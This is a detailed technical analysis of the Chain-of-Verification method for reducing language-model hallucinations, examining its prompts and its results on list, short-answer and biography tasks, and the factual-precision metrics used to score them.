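After the third step, the model has a draft and a list of answered questions, and some of the answers may conflict with the draft. The model then has to find the conflicts and write a corrected text. The plain form of this step does both in a single prompt, while factor+revise first compares each claim with its answer in a separate prompt.

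### The rewriting prompt

The plain rewriting prompt for biographies has three worked examples. Each shows a passage from a draft, some questions with their answers, and a revised passage. The new passage and its answered questions come last. With a made-up error about Marie Curie's year of birth, the end of the prompt would look like this:

```
Context: Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1876.
From another source,
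When was Marie Curie born? 1867.
Response:
```

A good response would be "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867." But the prompt has no written instruction to look for conflicts and no rule for settling them, so the model can only follow the pattern of the examples. Dhuliawala and colleagues say the model should base the new text on facts on which the two sources agree. Taken literally, this would remove the year, since the sources disagree about it.

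The model has to match each answer to the right claim, detect any disagreement, decide how to handle it and write fluent text, all in a single step. If it misses a conflict, the error stays in the final text even though the check was right. The draft is also back in its context, so the model can copy a wrong claim, as in the joint variant, although here the context also includes the verification answer.

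Splitting a biography into passages can also make it contradict itself, because the model rewrites each passage separately. If the model corrects a birthplace in the first sentence, the fifth may still mention "his native New York" unless another question tested that sentence.

### Labelling each claim first

In factor+revise, the model gets one fact from the draft with its question and answer, and starts its response with one of three labels:

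- **CONSISTENT**, followed by the fact.
- **INCONSISTENT**, followed by nothing.
- **PARTIALLY CONSISTENT**, followed by the part that agrees.

For the sentence about Curie, the model should choose the third label and write "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw." This is easier than the plain rewrite because the planning step has already paired the question with a fact, and the model only has to compare the answer with that fact. The extra comparison clearly improved the factual precision of the biographies.

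It's less clear how the labelled facts become a final answer. Dhuliawala and colleagues mention two procedures, so anyone building the method has to choose between them. If a program joins the consistent facts, factor+revise can only delete, because an INCONSISTENT label comes with no replacement. Curie's biography would lose her year of birth even though the model had just recalled it correctly. If a final prompt also contains the draft and the verification answers, the model can correct the year to 1867.

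The labels also don't cover an answer that has no bearing on the claim. The answer "1867" neither contradicts nor confirms that Curie was born in Warsaw. If "consistent" means "confirmed", the model should delete Warsaw, and it will delete many other true details that no question tested. If it means "not contradicted", untested details stay in and look as if they had passed a check.

### "From another source"

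Both prompts introduce the verification answers with the words "From another source", which is misleading because the same model wrote the draft and the answers. Dhuliawala and colleagues don't report trying any other wording, so we can only guess at its effect in CoVe, though related experiments offer some clues.

The wording of CoVe's prompts may make the model more willing to change the draft. The draft appears only as "Context", and neither version is marked as the model's own. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026), a study of moral questions, found that models stuck to a position far more often when the prompt presented it as their own earlier judgement than when it came from another AI, though the effect was much weaker in newer models.

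The model could also give the answers too much weight. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, told Gemma 3 12B, a small open model, that another model disagreed with it. Gemma adjusted its confidence 2 to 2.6 times as much as probability theory justified, though it changed its answer less often when it could see its first answer. Agreement between the draft and the answers can also be misleading, because the model may have made the same mistake twice. It is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate sources.

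A few words about a source can change how often a model abandons its answer. Tang and Lin (2026), in *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, gave models yes/no questions, each with a text meant to settle it, then told the models that another assistant had reached the opposite answer. GPT-4o-mini abandoned 10.0% of its correct answers when the prompt included nothing else about the assistant, and 16.9% when the prompt described the assistant as a specialist. Claude Sonnet 4 changed 7.8% of its answers after a specialist disagreed, but only 1.4% when the prompt added "but they may be wrong".

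CoVe's prompts don't indicate how reliable the other source is. Whether this information would help depends on the model. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026), Gemma's rate of following a wrong answer rose from 1.3% to 58.6% when the source's stated reliability went from 20% to 90%, while the rates for the GPT and Qwen models barely changed. Who the source is may matter less than whether the claim is in the context, since *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that models also follow a false claim when it comes from someone other than the user.

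### The Texas example

The earlier Texas example is more complicated than it looks. The paper's main text quotes only part of the draft, and the only date in that part is 1845, the year of the annexation. Based on that part alone, treating the 1836 answer about secession as a conflict looks like a false alarm.

But the quotation stops mid-sentence. A figure in the conference version by Dhuliawala and colleagues shows the whole draft, which answers a question about the main cause of the Mexican-American War. The sentence goes on to say that Mexico considered Texas part of its territory despite its "de facto secession in the 1835 Texas Revolution". A separate verification question checks the date of the annexation and confirms 1845. The answer 1836 conflicts with the draft's date of 1835 for the revolution.

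Even this mismatch is closer to a false alarm than to a real error. Fighting in the Texas Revolution began in October 1835, and Texas declared independence in March 1836. The draft gives the first year and the answer gives the second, so the draft needed at most a small clarification.

The final answer instead omits everything after the annexation, including the true statement that Mexico still considered Texas its own. None of the three questions in the figure tested that statement, which was one of the most useful in the draft because the user had asked what caused the war. A PARTIALLY CONSISTENT label could have kept it in the answer.

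False alarms cause many of the errors that other kinds of self-correction introduce. *MatSciBench* (2025) had five models review and revise their own answers to questions about materials science, which made 342 answers worse and 233 better. Of the right answers that became wrong, 69.6% did so because the model found a problem that wasn't there.

### Four outcomes for one claim

Suppose the comparison itself works perfectly. The draft's claim and the verification answer can each be right or wrong, which gives four combinations. The table divides the case where both are wrong into two, because the wrong answers may or may not agree. It also shows what happens if the model deletes a disputed claim, replaces it with the verification answer, or keeps it and flags it as doubtful.

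| Draft | Verification answer | Delete | Replace | Flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Truth stays | Truth stays | Truth stays |
| Right | Wrong | Truth lost | Error replaces truth | Truth looks doubtful |
| Wrong | Right | Error removed | Error corrected | Error looks doubtful |
| Wrong | Wrong, same error | Error stands | Error stands | Error stands |
| Wrong | Wrong, different error | Error removed | New error replaces old one | Error looks doubtful |

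If a draft says that Michael Bloomberg was born in New York and the verification answer is correctly Boston, replacing the birthplace fixes the error. If the verification answer is also New York, the method can't detect the mistake. If the draft correctly says Boston but the verification answer is New York, replacing the birthplace introduces an error.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, use much the same four cases to study self-correction in general. They measured how many right answers a model keeps and how many wrong ones it fixes, and found that prompts tend to improve one at the expense of the other. Averaged over three benchmarks, Llama 3 8B kept 90.9% of its right answers and fixed 29.3% of its wrong ones when they simply repeated the question. A prompt that told it to look for errors raised the share of wrong answers fixed to 48.7% but cut the share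 of right answers kept to 67.8%.

Worked examples had a similar effect. As Yang and colleagues included more examples of a model keeping a right answer, the model kept more right answers and fixed fewer wrong ones. If the three examples in CoVe's rewriting prompt all contain corrections, the model may therefore learn to make corrections whether or not the draft needs them.

### Which answer to trust

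A genuine conflict means at least one of the two answers is wrong, but it doesn't show which, and CoVe's prompts have no rule for deciding. Trusting the verification answer is the obvious choice, since short questions are usually easier, but whether this works depends on how good the draft was.

The earlier hypothetical draft had 60 right claims and 40 wrong ones. Its verification answers were right 80% of the time, and when the answer about a wrong claim was also wrong, it repeated the draft's error. The table adds a better draft, with 90 right claims and 10 wrong ones, checked in the same way.

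| Response to a conflict | Draft with 60 right, 40 wrong | Draft with 90 right, 10 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | 48 right, 8 wrong (precision 0.86) | 72 right, 2 wrong (precision 0.97) |
| Replace | 80 right, 20 wrong (precision 0.80) | 80 right, 20 wrong (precision 0.80) |
| Flag | 44 flags, 32 on real errors | 26 flags, 8 on real errors |

With the weaker draft, the verification answer is right in 32 of the 44 conflicts, and replacement adds 20 correct claims. With the better draft, the verification answer is right in only 8 of 26, and replacement lowers precision from 0.90 to 0.80. Replacement hurts the better draft because it has fewer errors to fix and more correct claims that a wrong verification answer can overwrite, even though the checker is no less accurate.

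Tang and Lin give the break-even point for yes/no decisions. Changing answers raises accuracy only if the share of wrong answers changed, divided by the share of right answers changed, exceeds the draft's ratio of right to wrong answers. For a draft that is 90% right, the model must be more than nine times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one. A model that changes 90% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones gains nothing, because in every hundred answers it fixes nine and spoils nine. The required ratio is even higher for facts such as dates, where a model can replace one wrong answer with another.

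Revision is much less likely to lower accuracy when the draft is weak. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro criticise and revise its answers to multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test. It changed 10.56% of all its answers from wrong to right and 9.32% from right to wrong, a small gain that could easily be due to chance. It spoiled about 27% of its right answers and fixed only 16% of its wrong ones, but accuracy still rose slightly because two thirds of its answers were initially wrong.

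Outside evidence or an explicit test would give the model a way to choose between conflicting answers. When Tang and Lin told three models to change an answer only if the supplied text supported the change, the number of answers they changed from right to wrong fell from 171 to 76. The instruction helped less when the other assistant also gave an argument. In Stav and colleagues' logic puzzles, a model could test each solution against the stated conditions, and no model changed more than 2.1% of its answers from right to wrong. A model answering from memory where Bloomberg was born has only its two conflicting answers to go on.

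**Deleting doubtful claims is the cautious choice, but it can also remove many accurate ones.** Dhuliawala and colleagues applied SelfCheckGPT, which looks for disagreements between several answers, to GPT-3 biographies at different thresholds. With one version of the method, the strictest threshold left 3.0 facts per biography, 76.5% of them supported by a reference source. The most lenient left 8.0 facts, 53.0% of them supported. The strictest threshold therefore left about 2.3 supported facts per biography, nearly half fewer than the 4.2 left by the most lenient.

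Flagging removes no claims from the draft, but it leaves the reader to check them. With the better draft in the table, a reader would have to look up 26 claims to find eight errors. That may be worthwhile for a medical leaflet but not for a pub quiz. Dhuliawala and colleagues point out that showing users the verification questions and answers could make the method's decisions easier to understand. A user who sees "New York" in the draft and "Boston" in the check at least knows what to look up.

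### New claims in the rewrite

CoVe checks the draft but not the final answer, so anything the model adds while rewriting goes unchecked. The model has several opportunities to add something.

If the model changes Bloomberg's birthplace to Boston, it makes a new claim based on a single verification answer that nothing else has tested. The answers can also add details beyond the question. In the example about New York politicians, the questions cover only birthplaces, but the answers also give full dates of birth. If the model includes these dates in the final text, it adds claims that no verification question covered.

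The model may also add new items to replace those it deletes. The final list in that example has Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez in second place. She may have been further down the draft, which the figure cuts short, or the model may have added her to replace deleted names. She was born in New York, but if the model added her during the rewrite, CoVe did not check her birthplace. Additions can be useful. In one of the paper's tests, CoVe raised recall as well as precision, which it could not have done by deleting alone.

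A second round of verification could catch some false claims added in the rewrite. It would only need questions about the new claims, since the factored variant always gives the same answer to the same question under greedy decoding. But the second rewrite could add more claims, so a program would need to limit the number of rounds or allow only deletions in the last one.

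## Measured effect on lists and short factual answers

In its first tests, chain-of-verification roughly doubled the precision of a model's lists, mainly by making them much shorter. It improved short factual answers by less, but with no net loss of correct answers. Dhuliawala and colleagues measured both effects on three closed-book tasks, using Llama 65B with greedy decoding. That model is now far behind the best ones, so the size of the gains is of historical interest, but the arithmetic behind them applies to any model.

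### The three tests

The Wikidata test has 56 questions of the form "Who are some politicians who were born in Boston?", with varying professions and cities. The answer key comes from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and typically has about 600 people per question, far more than a model lists.

The 55 Wiki-Category requests come from QUEST, a dataset built from the names of Wikipedia categories. The researchers kept only categories without logical operations such as "and" or "or", and put "Name some" in front of each one, as in "Name some Mexican animated horror films". Each request has only about eight correct answers, and the researchers considered this the harder of the two list tests.

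MultiSpanQA is normally a reading test whose questions each have several separate answers, like the earlier question about who invented the printing press and when. Here the model had to answer 418 of these questions from memory. The researchers chose factual questions with short answers to give it a reasonable chance of answering correctly.

The score for lists was the share of correct names among all the names pooled across questions. The score for MultiSpanQA was F1, which also penalizes missing answers.

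| Model and method | Wikidata, precision | Wiki-Category, precision | MultiSpanQA, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 65B, draft | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.39 |
| Llama 65B, joint | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.46 |
| Llama 65B, two-step | 0.36 | 0.21 | no result |
| Llama 65B, factored | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.48 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat, no examples | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat, step by step | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.17 |

Every variant of CoVe beat the draft on every task where the researchers tried it. Even the best lists were still mostly wrong, however.

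### What the checks removed

The averages per question on Wikidata show where the gain came from. Multiplying them by 56 gives the approximate totals.

| Version | Right names per question | Wrong names per question | Right names in total | Wrong names in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | 0.59 | 2.95 | 33 | 165 |
| Joint | 0.41 | 0.98 | 23 | 55 |
| Two-step | 0.38 | 0.68 | 21 | 38 |
| Factored | 0.38 | 0.79 | 21 | 44 |

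The two-step variant reduced the number of wrong names by 77% and the number of right names by 36%. Dhuliawala and colleagues call the loss of right names relatively small. It is small in absolute terms, since the variant removed about 12 right names and 127 wrong ones, but it is more than a third of the names the model had right.

The questions asked for lists, such as politicians born in Boston, but the final answers averaged only about one name each, and nearly two thirds of those names were wrong. Since there were only 21 correct names in total, at least 35 of the 56 final answers contained none, compared with at least 23 of the drafts.

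Deleting names at random would, on average, leave precision at 0.17, so the gain came from the checks picking out errors and not just from shortening the lists. But the researchers didn't compare CoVe with a simple rule such as keeping only the first name in each draft. That rule might beat random deletion if the model tends to start with the names it is most likely to get right.

### Precision after checking

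A short formula connects these losses to precision. Suppose a draft states *N* items and a share *p* of them is right. If checking keeps a share *k* of the right items and a share *m* of the wrong ones, then *pkN* right items and (1 − *p*)*mN* wrong ones remain. The new precision is the first number divided by the sum of both, and *N* cancels:

*p*′ = *pk* / (*pk* + (1 − *p*)*m*)

For the two-step variant on Wikidata:

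- *p* = 0.59 / (0.59 + 2.95) = 0.167
- *k* = 0.38 / 0.59 = 0.644
- *m* = 0.68 / 2.95 = 0.231
- *p*′ = 0.107 / (0.107 + 0.192) = 0.36

This result has to match the reported precision because *k* and *m* come from the same counts, so the match isn't independent evidence. The formula is useful because it separates the quality of the draft from the quality of the checking. Checking multiplies the ratio of right to wrong items by *k*/*m*, here about 2.8, which raised it from one right name for every five wrong ones in the draft to one for every 1.8 in the final answers.

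Precision rises whenever *k* is greater than *m*, which is equivalent to the earlier condition *a* + *b* > 1. A large rise from a poor draft is much harder, since going from 0.17 to 0.90 would require *k*/*m* to be about 45.

For the earlier draft with 90 right claims and 10 wrong ones, the Wikidata values of *k* and *m* would raise precision from 0.90 to 0.96, but the model would delete 32 right claims to remove 8 wrong ones. A model that writes better drafts would presumably also check them better, so this calculation shows the risk of applying old rates to new models and is not a forecast.

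The values of *k* and *m* are also net figures, because the model can add names while rewriting. If three of the 21 correct names in the final answers were new, only 18 of the original 33 were kept, or 55% instead of 64%. The published averages don't show whether this happened.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, use a closely related measure called verifier gain, which is the accuracy of the answers a checking model accepts minus the accuracy of all the answers. The corresponding figure for the two-step variant on Wikidata is 0.19. Lu and colleagues tested 37 models on nine benchmarks and found that models gained little from checking their own answers. They also found smaller gains on tasks that depend on recalling facts than on mathematics and logic puzzles, because checking a fact takes essentially the same knowledge as producing it.

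This problem may affect CoVe's list tests less, because recalling a named person's birthplace is a different task from finding people by birthplace. The models in Lu and colleagues' experiments also had the proposed answer in their context when they judged it, while CoVe's two-step and factored variants leave the draft out.

### Two rows that don't add up

The printed precision matches the number of correct items divided by the total number of items in every Wikidata row and most Wiki-Category rows, but not for the two-step and factored variants on Wiki-Category.

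| Version | Right items per request | Wrong items per request | Precision from the counts | Printed precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | 0.55 | 4.05 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Joint | 0.30 | 1.69 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Two-step | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| Factored | 0.52 | 1.52 | 0.25 | 0.22 |

Rounding can't explain either mismatch. The conference version by Dhuliawala and colleagues reprints the same numbers without comment.

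The precision figures are probably correct. The value of 0.22 appears again in the researchers' comparison of question types, and they name the factored variant as the best on this task, which would be inconsistent with a precision of 0.49 for the two-step variant. If the counts of right items are also correct, the counts of wrong items should be about 1.88 for two-step and 1.84 for factored. The two-step count of 0.52 wrong items matches the factored count of right items, so it may be a copying error. Only the original outputs could settle which figures are correct.

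If the counts are correct, the two-step variant removed 87% of the wrong items and was nearly twice as precise as the factored one. If the printed precision is correct instead, it removed about 54% and the two variants were almost equally precise. The earlier estimate of about two items per list in the factored run also relied on these counts. Using the printed precision would bring it closer to 2.4.

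If those counts are correct, chain-of-verification kept a larger share of the correct items here than on Wikidata. The two-step variant lost 9% of them and the factored variant about 5%. The joint variant lost 45% while raising precision from 0.12 to 0.15.

### Short factual answers

MultiSpanQA is the only one of the three tests for which Dhuliawala and colleagues report recall.

| Version | Precision | Recall | F1 |
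|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| Joint | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| Factored | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.48 |

Both measures rose, so the model must have added correct answers as well as removing wrong ones. If the researchers pooled the answers as they did for the lists, the drafts gave 38 right answers and 57 wrong ones for every 100 expected, and the factored variant gave 46 of each.

One likely explanation is that the model can replace a wrong answer to these questions instead of just deleting it. If a draft dates the first printing press to 1440 and the verification answer is 1450, the model can substitute the second date. A request for "some politicians" doesn't require another name when one is removed. The factored and joint variants had equal precision, so the factored variant's advantage also came entirely from recall.

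*Do I Really Know?* trains the model to check its short answers instead of prompting it to. In the training examples, a model answers a trivia question, answers a related verification question without its first answer in the context, and then answers the original question again. If the first and last answers disagree, the example ends with the model declining to answer. The training leaves out the wrong answers themselves so the model doesn't learn them.

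Before this training, Gemma 3 12B answered 76.8% of the trivia questions correctly and 23.1% wrongly. After one version of the training, it answered 70.9% correctly and 7.2% wrongly, and declined to answer the rest. In the formula, *k* is therefore 0.92 and *m* is 0.31. The trained model kept a much larger share of its right answers than Llama 65B did on Wikidata, and a somewhat larger share of its wrong ones. However, the tasks and models are too different for a direct comparison, and *Do I Really Know?* does not test CoVe. The training also relied on a larger model to write the verification questions for its examples.

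### The Llama 2 comparison

Llama 2 70B Chat was newer than Llama 65B and was trained to follow instructions, yet it scored below the Llama 65B drafts on all three tasks. Asking it to "think step by step" (chain-of-thought prompting) lowered its scores further. Dhuliawala and colleagues conclude from this that neither instruction training nor chain-of-thought reduces hallucination.

The comparison between Llama 65B and Llama 2 Chat is too uneven to support such a broad conclusion. Llama 65B had worked examples of each task in its prompt, while Llama 2 Chat had only the question. Llama 2 Chat tended to add extra text, so the researchers told it to list only the answers and then used a separate program to pick out the names. That program can miss MultiSpanQA answers that aren't names. For these reasons, the researchers expected the prompts with examples to do better.

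Chain-of-thought also made the lists longer. On Wikidata, the average number of names per answer rose from about 4.5 to 9.7. Correct names increased from 0.55 to 0.75, more than in any other run, while wrong names increased from 3.93 to 8.92. Some of the wrong names may be people the model mentioned in its reasoning without meaning to include them, since a program that extracts names can't easily separate them from the intended answers.

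In the conference version, Dhuliawala and colleagues narrow the claim to chain-of-thought without worked examples. They report no CoVe results for Llama 2 Chat on these tasks in either version, so the numbers don't show whether verification would have helped an instruction-trained model.

### Small samples and missing recall

Dhuliawala and colleagues give no error bars, and two of the three tests are small. A rough calculation that treats each name in the Wikidata answers as independent gives a 95% range of 0.11 to 0.22 for the draft's precision and 0.24 to 0.48 for the two-step variant's. The ranges don't overlap, so the improvement is unlikely to be luck. The true ranges are probably wider, because names in the same answer share a city and a profession and may tend to be right or wrong together.

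Differences between the variants are much less certain. The ranges for the joint variant (0.19 to 0.40) and the factored variant (0.21 to 0.44) both overlap heavily with the two-step variant's. On Wikidata, the two-step variant's lead over the factored one is about six wrong names in the whole test. MultiSpanQA is more informative because it has 418 questions with at least two expected answers each, which gives a margin of error on recall of about three percentage points either way. The rise from 0.38 to 0.46 is well outside that margin, but the gap between the joint and factored variants only just exceeds it.

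The list results don't include recall. Recall would mean little on Wikidata, because the question asks only for "some" people and a handful of names can't cover all 600. It matters more on Wiki-Category, where a complete answer has about eight items. Dividing the number of correct items by eight gives a recall of about 0.07 for the draft, 0.04 for the joint variant, and between 0.06 and 0.07 for the other two.

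These estimates give a rough F1 of 0.09 for the draft, 0.06 for joint and 0.10 for factored. By this measure, the joint variant made the lists worse, even though its precision went up, and the factored variant improved them only slightly. Whether that counts against CoVe depends on whether the user needs a complete list, as for a catalogue of Vietnamese orchids, or only two reliable examples.

### Checking candidates against documents

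All of these tests relied on the model's memory. In *Evaluation of retrieval-based QA on QUEST-LOFT*, Scales, Schärli and Bousquet (2025) of Google DeepMind tried a similar check with documents, using 100 QUEST questions and Wikipedia passages about 328 subjects. Unlike the Wiki-Category requests, many of these questions combine conditions, such as asking for films from either of two countries. The main model was Gemini 1.5 Pro, which newer models have since surpassed.

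Their best method has three steps.

1. A search program finds the 40 documents closest to the question.
2. The model lists candidate answers. For each one it quotes evidence for and against, explains its reasoning and gives a verdict of true or false.
3. The model judges each candidate again in a separate prompt, which contains the question, the candidate and only the documents cited for it.

The third step resembles the factored variant because each candidate gets its own prompt, and Scales and colleagues cite CoVe as their inspiration. But the model doesn't plan verification questions. It gets the candidate and the original question together, much like the "Does X answer the question?" template that did worst in the CoVe tests. However, it must give evidence and reasoning before its verdict, and it has a text to consult. It also reconsiders candidates it rejected in the second step, so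 checking can restore right answers as well as remove wrong ones.

Scales and colleagues scored each question separately and then averaged the scores, so the F1 figures below are not the harmonic means of the precision and recall columns.

| Method, with 40 retrieved documents | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt with worked examples | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Candidates with evidence and reasoning | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
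| The same, then separate checks | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Separate checks only, on every retrieved document | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.77 |

Asking for evidence in the first answer raised F1 by 0.14, and the separate checks added only 0.02. Skipping the first answer and checking every retrieved document took far more model calls and found more of the right answers, but it also let in many wrong ones. The researchers conclude that a better first prompt provides most of the benefit of verification with fewer model calls.

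The documents probably matter more than either. For comparison, Scales and colleagues cite an earlier closed-book method that merged several of ChatGPT's lists by voting and reached a precision of 0.123 and a recall of 0.104 on QUEST questions. Their own task was easier in one important respect, because a collection of 328 subjects is simple to search and the top 40 results included 99% of the documents needed.

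They also measured the checking step separately, on 371 candidates that were either correct or had been wrongly included in earlier answers. The basic check was right 83% of the time and accepted 89% of the correct candidates. Its precision of 0.84 implies that it accepted roughly a quarter of the wrong ones. On Wikidata, Llama 65B kept a similar share of wrong names but only 64% of the right ones. The comparison is loose because the candidates differ, but it suggests that access to a text mainly helps the check keep correct answers.

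At those rates, simple deletion would have raised the precision of the second-step lists from 0.92 to about 0.98, but the actual figure was 0.93. One reason may be that the same model had already accepted the remaining wrong candidates after reading the same documents, which made them harder to catch the second time. Some wrong candidates may also have returned when the model reconsidered its rejections.

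Even the gain of 0.02 is doubtful. Scales and colleagues warn that using only 100 questions limits the statistical significance of their results, and the direction of the effect changed with the prompt. When the model wrote free-form notes before its structured answer, adding checks that also used notes lowered F1 from 0.76 to 0.74. The researchers also wrote 28 simpler questions without combined conditions, the closest match to the Wiki-Category requests. On these, F1 was 0.75 before the separate checks and 0.74 after.

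The answer key was also unreliable. When the researchers checked it by hand, they found so many wrong or debatable entries that they attributed at least a third of the errors in an earlier study to the key. Wiki-Category draws on the same dataset, so some items counted against Llama 65B may have been correct. With a precision of 0.12, most of its errors were surely real. But the final lists had only about two items each, so a few corrections to the key could noticeably change their scores.

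## Measured effect on long-form answers

In the original paper, chain-of-verification raised the share of supported facts in a model's biographies from 56% to 71%. In a later test with newer models and a measure that also rewards completeness, the method barely changed a large model's scores and clearly lowered a small model's. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the two measures treat short answers very differently.

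### How FActScore and VeriScore work

A program can look up each item in a list, but one sentence of a biography may contain several facts, some right and some wrong. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) found this mixture in 40% of ChatGPT's sentences, so their measure, FActScore, scores individual facts instead of sentences.

1. A language model splits the biography into "atomic facts", short sentences with one piece of information each.
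2. A program finds passages about each fact in a reference source, normally Wikipedia.
3. An evaluator, usually another language model, judges whether the passages support the fact.
4. The biography's score is the percentage of its facts that have support, and a model's FActScore is the average over its biographies.

Take a made-up biography of two sentences: "Marie Curie was a physicist who was born in Warsaw in 1867. She won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903 and the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1912." It might split into seven facts:

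- Curie was a physicist.
- She was born in Warsaw.
- She was born in 1867.
- She won the Nobel Prize in Physics.
- She won the physics prize in 1903.
- She won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry.
- She won the chemistry prize in 1912.

Only the last is wrong (the year was 1911), so the score is 6/7, or 85.7.

An unsupported fact is not always false. Min and colleagues examined 30 unsupported facts from PerplexityAI, a service that combines a language model with a search engine, and found that a sentence in Wikipedia contradicted 13 of them. Another seven were missing from the relevant page, which would probably have mentioned them if they were true. Some of the rest were opinions or had been mislabeled by the human raters.

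FActScore measures precision, so a biography can score 100 and still omit the most important events of a person's life. It also excludes any request the model declines to answer. In *DHI* (2026), a 70-billion-parameter chat model scores 64.4 but answers only about half the requests, while a 7-billion-parameter model without chat training answers all of them and scores 23.6. Part of that gap may come from the chat model declining to write about obscure people. Min and colleagues recommend reporting the abstention rate and the average number of facts alongside the score. *Beyond Precision* (2026) measures both recall and precision on the same 183 biography requests.

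VeriScore, which dates from 2024, also splits an answer into claims, but it extracts fewer and larger ones and checks them against web search results. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) sets out the formulas. If an answer makes *A* claims, *S* of them have support, and a good answer should contain *K* correct claims, then:

- precision = *S* / *A*
- recall = *S* / *K*, or 1 if *S* is larger than *K*

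As long as *S* is no larger than *K*, their harmonic mean simplifies to F1 = 2*S* / (*A* + *K*).

Nobody knows how many correct claims an ideal biography has, so researchers have to choose *K*. One team that tested CoVe set *K* to the median number of claims per answer for each set of requests, which was 43 for biographies. Suppose VeriScore finds four claims in the text about Curie: her profession, her birth in Warsaw in 1867, the 1903 prize and the 1912 prize. The table shows what happens if the model leaves the wrong claim alone, deletes it or corrects it.

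| Version | FActScore | VeriScore precision | VeriScore recall | VeriScore F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | 85.7 | 0.75 | 0.07 | 0.128 |
| Chemistry prize deleted | 100 | 1.00 | 0.07 | 0.130 |
| Year corrected to 1911 | 100 | 1.00 | 0.09 | 0.170 |

Deletion and correction both produce a perfect FActScore. VeriScore F1 barely rises after the deletion, and all three F1 values are low because two sentences can't cover much of a person's life.

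### The 2023 biography test

Dhuliawala and colleagues again used Llama 65B, now on the benchmark by Min and colleagues, in which every request is "Tell me a bio of" followed by a name. The last two columns below are rough estimates, made by multiplying the average score by the average number of facts. The true averages would differ somewhat if, for example, longer biographies were less accurate than shorter ones.

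| Version | FActScore | Facts per biography | Supported, estimate | Unsupported, estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | 55.9 | 16.6 | 9.3 | 7.3 |
| Joint | 60.8 | 12.8 | 7.8 | 5.0 |
| Factored | 63.7 | 11.7 | 7.5 | 4.2 |
| Factor+revise | 71.4 | 12.3 | 8.8 | 3.5 |

Factor+revise, which labels each claim before the rewrite, removed about half of the unsupported facts and only about 5% of the supported ones. The factored variant removed fewer unsupported facts but lost about 20% of the supported ones. This extra step seems to have made the deletions more accurate, perhaps because the model could keep the part of a claim that agreed with the verification answer.

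A rough calculation shows how much this matters if completeness counts. Suppose a good biography should have 16.6 supported facts, the average length of a draft. The VeriScore formula then gives an F1 of 0.56 for the draft, 0.53 for both the joint and factored variants, and 0.61 for factor+revise. The joint and factored variants shortened the biographies too much to come out ahead, even though their precision rose. (FActScore and VeriScore split and check texts differently, so these aren't real VeriScore results.)

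These scores also have no reported margins of error. If the researchers used all 183 people in the benchmark and the scores of individual biographies had a standard deviation of 25 points, each average would have a margin of error of about plus or minus 3.6 points. The 2.9-point gap between the joint and factored variants could then easily be due to chance, but the 15.5-point gain from the draft to factor+revise would be too large for chance to explain.

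### The comparison with ChatGPT and PerplexityAI

The result attracted interest partly because an open model without a search engine beat two commercial systems. The table repeats the scores that Dhuliawala and colleagues took from Min and colleagues, along with the same rough estimate of supported facts.

| System | FActScore | Facts per biography | Supported, estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 58.7 | 34.7 | 20.4 |
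| PerplexityAI | 61.6 | 40.8 | 25.1 |
| Llama 65B with factor+revise | 71.4 | 12.3 | 8.8 |

All three systems are now outdated, and the comparison was doubtful even in 2023. The scores came from an automatic evaluator that accepted a fact only if it passed two tests. In the first, a small Llama model judged the fact using Wikipedia passages. The second hid the words of the fact and estimated how well the reference text predicted them. Min and colleagues also had people rate the same ChatGPT and PerplexityAI biographies. The human score for ChatGPT was 58.3, almost identical to the automatic one, but PerplexityAI's was 71.5, nearly ten points above its automatic score and about level with CoVe's 71.4.

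Nobody reports human ratings of the CoVe biographies, so we can't conclude that CoVe and PerplexityAI are equal. The automatic evaluator may have underrated CoVe's biographies as well as PerplexityAI's. A strict evaluator tends to reject some true facts, which lowers the score of a mostly correct text more. But PerplexityAI often copied its search results, so its text may also have been unusual in ways that made the evaluator less accurate.

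A biography with 12 facts also has a scoring advantage over one with 41. Min and colleagues found that facts near the end of a biography were less accurate for every system they tested, likely because well-known details come first and early errors lead to later ones. Dhuliawala and colleagues tested for this effect by shortening Llama 2 70B Chat's biographies, the longest in their comparison, to ten sentences. The score rose only from 41.3 to 42.7, and they concluded that scores are comparable across lengths.

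However, at ChatGPT's average of 4.4 facts per sentence, the biographies shortened to ten sentences would still have had about 44 facts, more than three times as many as the CoVe ones. A fairer test would have cut every system's text to its first 12 facts.

The researchers also divided the results by how common the facts were. CoVe helped with both rare and common facts, and it beat PerplexityAI on the more common ones. PerplexityAI did better on very rare facts, which a search engine can find even if the model never learned them. Even with search, PerplexityAI's score in the human ratings by Min and colleagues fell by half from the most common subjects to the rarest, while ChatGPT's fell from 80% to 16%.

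### Different evaluators, different scores

A FActScore result depends on which models split the text into facts and judge them. In *OpenFActScore*, Lage and Ostermann (2025) replaced the original evaluators with freely available models and rescored existing biographies from ten systems. The table shows five of those systems. Each column heading lists the model that split the text, then the model that judged the facts.

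| Author of the biographies | InstructGPT, ChatGPT | InstructGPT, Llama | Olmo, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 73.1 | 59.9 | 50.1 |
| ChatGPT | 71.6 | 60.4 | 46.5 |
| Alpaca 65B | 55.6 | 46.3 | 37.1 |
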